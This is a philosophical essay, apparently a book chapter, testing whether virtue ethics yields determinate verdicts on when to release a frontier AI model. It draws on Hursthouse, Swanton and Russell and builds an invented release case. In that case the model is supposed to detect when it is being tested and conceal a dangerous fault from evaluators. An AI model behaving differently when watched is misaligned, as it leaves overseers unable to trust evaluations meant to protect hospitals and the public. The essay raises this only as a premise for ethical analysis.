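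National citizens' assemblies have a mixed record. In Ireland, 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country end its near-total ban on abortion, and two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In France, 150 citizens spent about nine months on climate policy. President Macron had promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but his government later weakened or dropped many of them. An assembly has only the power that a government or the voters give it, and nine months is too long for a decision about a single model. An assembly could more usefully settle how much risk people are willing to bear and for what benefits, and leave evaluators to judge whether a given model stays within those limits.

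Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* questions why discussion of AI and democracy has focused on deliberation and selection by lot, and offers an account of politics based on "contentious publics" instead. People who organise and make demands have changed the pace of a technology before. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists pressed American regulators into giving patients earlier access to experimental drugs. They knew what delay meant because they and their friends were dying. A randomly selected assembly might have included none of them, although it could have called them as witnesses.

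China poses a harder problem for a global assembly. If the assembly's members reflected the world's population, about one in six would be Chinese. Their government punishes some kinds of public speech, so Washington might not believe that those members spoke freely. If the organisers left them out, Beijing would have no reason to accept the assembly as a witness.

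## Whether the virtues give determinate verdicts

An executive who wants to be humble, brave and wise still has to decide what to do about a finished model. The people giving her opposite advice may want the same virtues. If thinking about character does not help her choose, she may reasonably wonder what use it is.

### The objection

Philosophers have long made this complaint about virtue ethics. H. A. Prichard, an early twentieth-century Oxford philosopher, was disappointed that Aristotle's ethics did not tell people what they ought to do. Louden (1984) revived the charge in *On Some Vices of Virtue Ethics*. He wrote that people expect an ethical theory to tell them something about how to act, and that virtue ethics seemed to him "structurally unable to say much of anything about this issue" (quoted in Yu).

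Vallor's version of virtue ethics looks especially open to the objection that the virtues don't give determinate verdicts. Huff writes in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that Vallor provides the outlines of an ethic but leaves most of its content to be determined. He also quotes her admission that people have "never been less certain what honesty as a virtue looks like".

Vallor's account of humility shows the problem. She places humility between blind techno-optimism, the assumption that more technology can always repair the harm technology does, and blind techno-pessimism, the assumption that the gains rarely justify the risks. Hardly anyone in the dispute over pace fits either description. Amodei wants advanced AI and fears it. Lifland would stop now, but his group's plan still ends in superintelligence. Thompson comes closest to blind optimism, but he accepts that things might end in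 disaster. All three could call themselves humble by this definition.

How damaging this is depends on how much guidance people should expect. Duclos (2013), in *Virtue Ethics and Action Guidance*, compares an ethical theory to a guide on Mount Everest. A good guide cannot make the climb for his client, and a keen climber would not want instructions for every step. But a guide who says only "Make smart choices" is no help. Duclos thinks virtue ethics should offer a range of acceptable actions, which falls between these extremes. Such a range is less specific than a determinate verdict, which selects one option or a narrow range, but it must still exclude some options.

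### Rules made from virtue words

The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse replies that virtue ethics has plenty of rules. Each virtue yields an instruction, such as "do what is honest", and each vice yields a prohibition, such as "do not do what is dishonest". She calls these v-rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics*, which she co-wrote, adds that we have many more words for vices than for virtues, and that much of the useful guidance comes from the vices. It lists several dozen kinds of conduct to avoid, including conduct that is irresponsible, incautious, presumptuous, short-sighted or mercenary. A company that ignored a serious fault to meet a sales target would probably show all five vices.

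But the same list includes "unenterprising", "pusillanimous" and "feeble". Huang could use these words against Lifland, who could reply with "incautious". Each would be appealing to a good v-rule, but neither rule would show who had described the situation correctly.

Duclos's deeper worry is that virtue words guide people only where a shared way of life gives those words content. He takes an example from Jonathan Lear's book *Radical Hope*, about the Crow people of North America. A Crow warrior who wanted to act courageously knew that this might mean stealing an enemy's horse. After the Crow moved to a reservation in the late nineteenth century, stealing a horse was merely a crime, and they could no longer use their old idea of courage to decide what to do.

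AI developers have a milder version of this problem. They have had only a few years to agree on what makes a training run reckless, and the systems have kept changing, whereas civil engineers have had generations to agree on what makes a bridge design reckless. Other words, such as "dishonest", apply to AI much as they always did. A developer who says a system is safe after its own testers have reported a danger is dishonest in the same way as a merchant who says his ship is sound after his own inspector has reported rot. V-rules therefore help developers most with decisions that resemble ones people already know how to judge.

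*Virtue Ethics, Narrative, and Revisionary Accounts of Rightness* (Kawall 2021) quotes a general test from Hursthouse (1999), on which an action is right if it is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances, with an exception for tragic dilemmas. Kawall describes two well-known kinds of counterexample. A habitual liar who wants to reform might keep a journal of his lies, which an honest person would never need to do. A virtuous squash player who has just lost would walk over to shake the winner's hand, but a bad-tempered one probably should not, because she might punch him.

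Developers resemble the squash player. A company with a share price to protect badly needs to let outsiders block a release, though a company that always read its evidence fairly would need this check much less. An executive who asked only what an ideal developer would do could therefore talk herself out of the safeguards her company needs.

Daniel Russell, who accepts Hursthouse's definition, answers that virtue ethicists use "right" to mean morally excellent. Liezl van Zyl has explored a similar answer without fully endorsing it. On Russell's view, the liar ought to keep his journal, but keeping it is not excellent enough to count as right. Kawall objects that this changes the subject, because people normally expect "right" to guide action. His objection matters here because the executive wants to know what she ought to do, not whether she will deserve praise. She would do better to ask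 what a virtuous person would advise someone with her faults and temptations to do.

### Dilemmas without a solution

Two v-rules can seem to conflict, as when honesty requires a doctor to give a patient devastating news but kindness requires him to keep quiet. In *Resolvable Dilemmas*, a chapter of *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), Hursthouse points out that duty-based ethics has the same problem. She thinks that someone with practical wisdom can resolve many such conflicts, but she does not assume that everyone can always find a solution. In an irresolvable dilemma, a person has to choose between two equally wrong acts, or between two requirements neither of which overrides the other, and a theory that gave an answer would be mistaken.

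Other philosophers disagree. *Moral Dilemmas* (1995) argues that a moral theory should not allow for situations that have no right answer, although it accepts that the right answer often involves serious moral loss.

Even if Hursthouse is correct, her reply is easy to abuse. An executive who cannot decide whether to release a model may not know enough. If another month of testing would settle the question, she has no excuse for treating the choice as a tragedy. To show that a decision about pace was irresolvable, someone would have to show that the options would still be balanced once all the facts were known, and most disputes about pace are far from that point.

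Hursthouse takes a more useful idea, the "remainder", from earlier writing on dilemmas. A person who resolves a dilemma correctly may still have reason for regret, or owe someone an apology or compensation. A developer that rightly delays a medical model still owes something to the patients who were waiting for it, perhaps a small supervised trial. If it rightly releases a risky model, it should be ready to compensate the people the model harms. So even where the virtues don't settle whether to delay or release, they can determine what the developer must do afterwards.

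### Hitting a virtue's target

Christine Swanton judges actions by whether they succeed, a view she proposed in *A Virtue Ethical Account of Right Action* (2001) and developed further in a 2003 book. She holds that every virtue has a target. Generosity aims to benefit other people by sharing with them, and courage aims to control fear and handle danger. An act is generous if it hits the target of generosity, and right if it is virtuous overall. People can hit a target without having the virtue, as when a mean man gives a large sum to famine relief, and virtuous people can miss.

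In one of her examples, which is close to the question of pace, wise and benevolent officials might restrict genetically modified food because people know too little about its dangers. If the food was in fact safe, their caution was still wise, but it missed a target of benevolence, which was to give people cheaper and more plentiful food. Similarly, a developer could delay a model for excellent reasons and later find that the delay had only kept a safe medicine from sick people.

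This is a sensible way to judge a past decision, because it separates whether an executive deserves blame from whether things went well. It helps her less when she is deciding, since she cannot yet know whether she will hit the target. Swanton accepts this and says her account of rightness is not meant as a method for choosing.

Swanton also describes three standards that an act might have to meet: being the best available or tied for best, being good enough, or not being vicious overall. She prefers the first but keeps a separate category for acts that are "all right". How determinate the virtues are depends partly on which standard is used. Few options meet the strictest, while the loosest allows an executive to do anything that is not vicious overall.

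Swanton denies that we can find the right act by counting the virtues in its favour. She imagines a man called Tim who leaves a conference discussion he badly wants to join and goes to talk to a lonely stranger. This is kind, but Tim is always sacrificing himself in this way and has resolved to stop, and the stranger could have made more effort. She therefore thinks the kindness counts against the act in this case.

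In a dissertation on virtue ethics, Loveless objects to this general approach. A teacher who finds her grading unfair normally takes that as a reason to change it, without first asking whether the unfairness might be a merit in the circumstances. Loveless's point seems right for the clearest vices. If an executive said she had deceived hospitals about a danger but that the deception was virtuous overall, most people would think she had not understood what was wrong with it. Tim's example is more persuasive because kindness to a stranger was optional in the first place.

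### Virtues that never conflict

According to an old doctrine, virtues properly understood never conflict. Aristotle thought that nobody could fully have one virtue without practical wisdom, and that anyone with practical wisdom would have all the others. *The Full Unity of the Virtues* (2014) defends something close to this view but acknowledges that most philosophers now reject it.

The doctor's conflict then disappears, because hiding the truth was never truly kind. The 2016 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that people with practical wisdom do not hide a hurtful truth from someone who really needs to know it in the belief that they are doing him good. Similarly, courage could never count in favor of a reckless release, because such a release would be rash rather than courageous.

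If the doctrine is true, the virtues never require opposite actions, but an executive may still not know what to do. Suppose one board member thinks a six-week delay is prudent and another thinks it is cowardly. Before they heard of the doctrine, they might have said humility and courage conflicted. Now each says the other has misunderstood courage, and they are no closer to agreeing.

Nobody who accepts the doctrine can excuse a dishonest decision by calling it brave. A weaker claim also rules out this excuse. Bailey, in *What Knowledge Is Necessary for Virtue?*, reports Gary Watson's view that someone can fully possess one virtue without fully possessing the rest, as long as she is sensitive to what the others demand. This is easier to believe, because most of us know somebody who is very generous but not especially brave.

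### A list with no end

To judge whether an act is virtuous overall, people need to know which virtues count. Vallor calls her list of twelve provisional, and Huff has proposed two more. According to Alfano, in *Virtues, Intelligences, and Situations*, Russell (2009) argues in *Practical Intelligence and the Virtues* that if every new kind of situation brings a new virtue, the list will be infinite, and a theory with an infinite list "cannot make sense of the notion of overall virtuousness".

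Russell's solution is to treat a few virtues as cardinal and the rest as special forms of them. Magnificence, the virtue of spending well on a grand scale, becomes a kind of generosity, because anyone with the magnificent person's reasons also has the generous person's. Vallor's list could shrink in the same way. For example, the discretion that Huff wants to add might be part of honesty, which already involves telling the truth to the right people at the right time.

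Alfano thinks Russell has solved a problem that does not exist. A single object can stand in some relation to infinitely many others, so a person could in principle act in accordance with infinitely many virtues. At worst, checking an act against every virtue would take a very long time. That answers Russell's claim about what is possible, but it does not help an executive, who has to finish checking before she acts.

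The open list matters more for approving an option than for rejecting one. Suppose, as Loveless's example suggests, that a serious violation of one virtue is enough to make an act wrong. Adding a virtue to the list can then only rule out more options. An executive can be confident that deceiving the hospitals is wrong before the list is complete, but if she approves a release, it could always turn out to violate a virtue she had not considered. On Swanton's view, even the rejection is less secure, because an additional virtue might change the overall balance.

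### One release and five options

Russell writes that the idea of a virtuous person gives us a way of "modeling practical problems, not solving them". An invented case shows how much such a model can help a developer.

A company has a finished model that passes all its tests. Outside evaluators doubt that these tests would reveal a dangerous fault, because the model often seems to detect when it is being tested. They fear that criminals could use the model to shut down hospital computers, and that patients would die before the company could withdraw it. They have named three further tests, which would take six weeks and have an even chance of exposing the fault if it exists. Researchers would use the model to develop medicines, so waiting would delay that work. A rival is two months behind. During any wait, the company would use the model only for testing.

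The table gives one reading of what each virtue implies. "Permits" means a person with the virtue could choose the option given these facts.

| Option | Humility | Courage | Practical wisdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now and conceal the doubt | Forbids: the company hides its limitation | Forbids: fear of losing sales leads it to do wrong | Forbids: hospitals need to know so that they can prepare |
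| Release now and disclose the doubt | Forbids: the company admits the doubt but ignores it in deciding | Permits: it accepts criticism openly, and some risks to others are justified | Forbids: a short wait could prevent deaths and would end before the rival catches up |
| Wait six weeks for the named tests | Permits: it looks for evidence it lacks | Permits: it accepts a loss for a good reason | Permits: the tests address the doubt and have an end date |
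| Wait until the evaluators are satisfied | Permits: it accepts that others may judge its tests better | Permits: it risks losing its lead | Permits, if the evaluators say what would satisfy them |
| Shelve the model and stop frontier training | Permits: it may doubt that it can make such systems safe | Permits, if it acts from conviction and not from fear of blame | Permits, if it has reasons beyond the doubt about this model |

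The virtues rule out both immediate releases, one more firmly than the other. All three also rule out concealment. The company might have good reason to keep technical details from criminals, but it can tell hospitals that the evaluators are worried without explaining how to carry out an attack.

The case against an open release is more debatable. In the table, courage permits the release because leaders sometimes have to accept risks on other people's behalf. Someone who believes the virtues never conflict would say the release is rash, since the hospitals would face a danger that six weeks of work might remove. Thompson might reply that the hospitals could protect themselves once warned. That would be a good argument if they could do so within days, but most could not.

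Waiting for the evaluators would be unwise if they could always think of one more test. The company would then have given up its own judgement without getting a clear standard in return. So waiting can be practically wise only if the evaluators say in advance what result would satisfy them.

Stopping has to include shelving the finished model, because a company that only ended its training runs would still have to decide whether to release it. Doubt about one set of tests is a weak reason to give up frontier AI for good. Lifland has stronger reasons, including his belief that researchers need many years to learn how to align much more capable systems. If he is right, practical wisdom might require developers to stop, but nothing in this case shows whether he is right.

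No entry in the table is "requires". Humility requires the company to take the doubt seriously, but the company could do that by waiting six weeks, waiting for the evaluators or stopping altogether. The virtues therefore make clear whether to release the model today, but not how long to wait.

### Changing one fact

Suppose the three named tests would reveal nothing, because the model would recognise them too. Waiting to learn would then be pointless, as the inequality in the discussion of humility showed. This rules out the six-week wait, which had looked like the sensible middle course. The company would release the same model six weeks later, knowing no more than before, and customers might wrongly think it safer.

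This also weakens the case against an open release, which rested largely on the value of the tests. The company may now release the model and disclose the doubt if the danger is small enough to accept. Otherwise, it has to hold the model back until someone invents a better test, or abandon it. Whether the danger is acceptable depends on how likely the fault is and how many people it could kill. Concealing the doubt is still wrong, because hospitals need the warning just as much.

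Now suppose the tests do work, but the rival is only two weeks behind. If the company waited six weeks, it would lose its lead. Yet an early release would not stop the rival's model from harming hospitals, and would expose them to two doubtful models instead of one. The company therefore has a stronger commercial reason to hurry, but its moral reason is no stronger.

If the company's model could find and repair the weaknesses that the rival's model might exploit, a wise executive would look beyond the five options and give the company's model to hospital security staff first. Real decisions often allow this kind of solution, and someone who only compares the listed options will miss it.

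### Three reasons for disagreement

Two board members who accept everything in the table could still disagree about what to do. They might disagree about facts. One thinks the named tests would probably expose the fault, and the other thinks the model would detect that it was being tested and not show the fault. They can at least look for evidence, for example by planting a fault in a copy of the model and checking whether the tests find it.

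They might instead agree on the facts but give different weight to competing goods. Suppose both believe that an immediate release has a 1 per cent chance of causing 200 deaths in hospitals, and that if they wait six weeks, two patients will die because a medicine arrives late. On average, two people die either way. One board member thinks it is worse to cause deaths than to fail to prevent them, while the other thinks only the number of deaths matters. Testing the model won't settle this, so they have to argue about it, and they should listen to the people whose lives are at stake.

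They might also agree on the facts and the weights, and both vote to wait, but disagree about whether an immediate release would have been "reckless", because the word is vague. Taking a one in ten chance of killing hundreds of people is clearly reckless and taking a one in a billion chance clearly is not, but nobody can say exactly where recklessness begins. For most purposes this does not matter, but it matters a great deal if a law or company policy forbids reckless releases, because someone then has to choose a figure.

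People can even disagree about whether a trait is a virtue. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre points out that the New Testament praises humility, while Aristotle seems to have counted it as a vice, opposed to the proper pride of a great man. The founder of an AI company who believes he is fit to change history might side with Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that cultures disagree about rules of conduct at least as much as they disagree about virtues. This shows that virtue ethics is no worse off than its rivals, but it would not persuade the founder that humility is a virtue.

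Amodei and Lifland disagree largely about facts, since they differ on how long they expect alignment to take. Thompson disagrees with both of them partly because he gives so much weight to freedom. More evidence about alignment might lead Amodei and Lifland to agree without changing Thompson's view.

### Would another method do better?

Someone who compares benefits and drawbacks can, in principle, always choose an option. Suppose the choice is between waiting six weeks and waiting a further 13 weeks to satisfy the evaluators, and the longer wait raises the chance of finding the fault, if there is one, from 50 to 70 per cent. Leaving the rival aside, suppose also that a disaster would be as bad as losing 1,000 weeks of the good that a safe model does.

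If the chance that the model has the fault is 2 per cent, the extra wait prevents an average loss worth 0.2 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 4 weeks of benefits. Waiting also means losing about 13 weeks of benefits, so the company should stop after six weeks. If the chance is 10 per cent, the extra wait prevents an average loss worth 20 weeks and loses about 12, so the company should continue. The calculation gives a definite answer each time, but nobody in the case knows whether the chance is nearer 2 or 10 per cent.

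The calculation is still useful because it shows the executive which number to investigate, but it is less reliable as a protection against concealment. An analyst who counted lost sales and assumed that nobody would find out could conclude that hiding the doubt was best. A careful analyst would include the loss of trust and the hospitals' chance to prepare, and would probably reach the opposite conclusion. But the company's own analysts would be under pressure to leave both out.

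Fixed rules also produce definite answers, but those answers can conflict. If a model has passed a company's tests but the evaluators object, "release any model that passes the tests in our policy" means releasing it today, while "never release a model while the evaluators object" means waiting. A reasonable company might have adopted either rule. Choosing between them takes the same judgement that the rules were supposed to replace, though a company that chooses in advance is less likely to be swayed by the sales it would lose by waiting.

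A company that adopted both rules would need to say which has priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* doubts that people can put moral rules in a fixed order. For example, preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but not when the harm is slight and the promise is very important. Similarly, according to the encyclopedia's entry on virtue ethics, philosophers working on medical ethics in the 1960s and 1970s increasingly agreed on general rules but still took opposite sides on controversial cases.

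Louden did not want to abandon virtue. Waller (2017), in *Robert Louden 'The Vices of Virtue Ethics'*, quotes his conclusion that we should see virtue and rules as "adding up, rather than cancelling each other out". A developer could combine them here by using the virtues to reject both immediate releases, comparing benefits and drawbacks to choose among the waits, and then committing itself to the result before knowing whether it would be convenient.

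### When a range of answers is enough

Ruling out some options without choosing among the rest is not always a defect. A building code forbids houses that would collapse or burn too easily, but the architect still chooses the design. This is not a failure of the code, because many different houses are safe enough.

There is also a reason to expect more from prohibitions than from ideals. Lomasky (2019), in *The Impossibility of a Virtue Ethic*, argues that real virtue is excellent and therefore rare, so most people in most situations cannot respond as a virtuous person would. He thinks nearly everyone's moral task is to moderate their vices. If he is right, it would be unrealistic to expect a board of directors to find the wisest release date, but reasonable to expect it not to deceive hospitals. The prohibitions have some force here, since they exclude the two options that would bring in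 money soonest.

The comparison with a building code fails in one respect. One homeowner's choice among safe designs has little effect on the neighbours. The company's options range from a six-week wait to giving up frontier AI, and what each option achieves depends partly on what other developers do. If five developers all act within the permitted range, and four wait a year while the fifth waits six weeks, the public will face any danger that the fifth developer's tests missed.

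A considerate driver knows that she should keep to the same side of the road as everyone else, but she can't work out from consideration alone whether that should be the left or the right, so someone has to decide for all drivers. The length of a waiting period for frontier models is less arbitrary, because one day would be too short to learn anything and ten years would lead to many deaths. But even a humble, courageous and wise developer could not work out that 60 days is right and 70 is wrong, so developers who want to wait together will need someone to pick a number.
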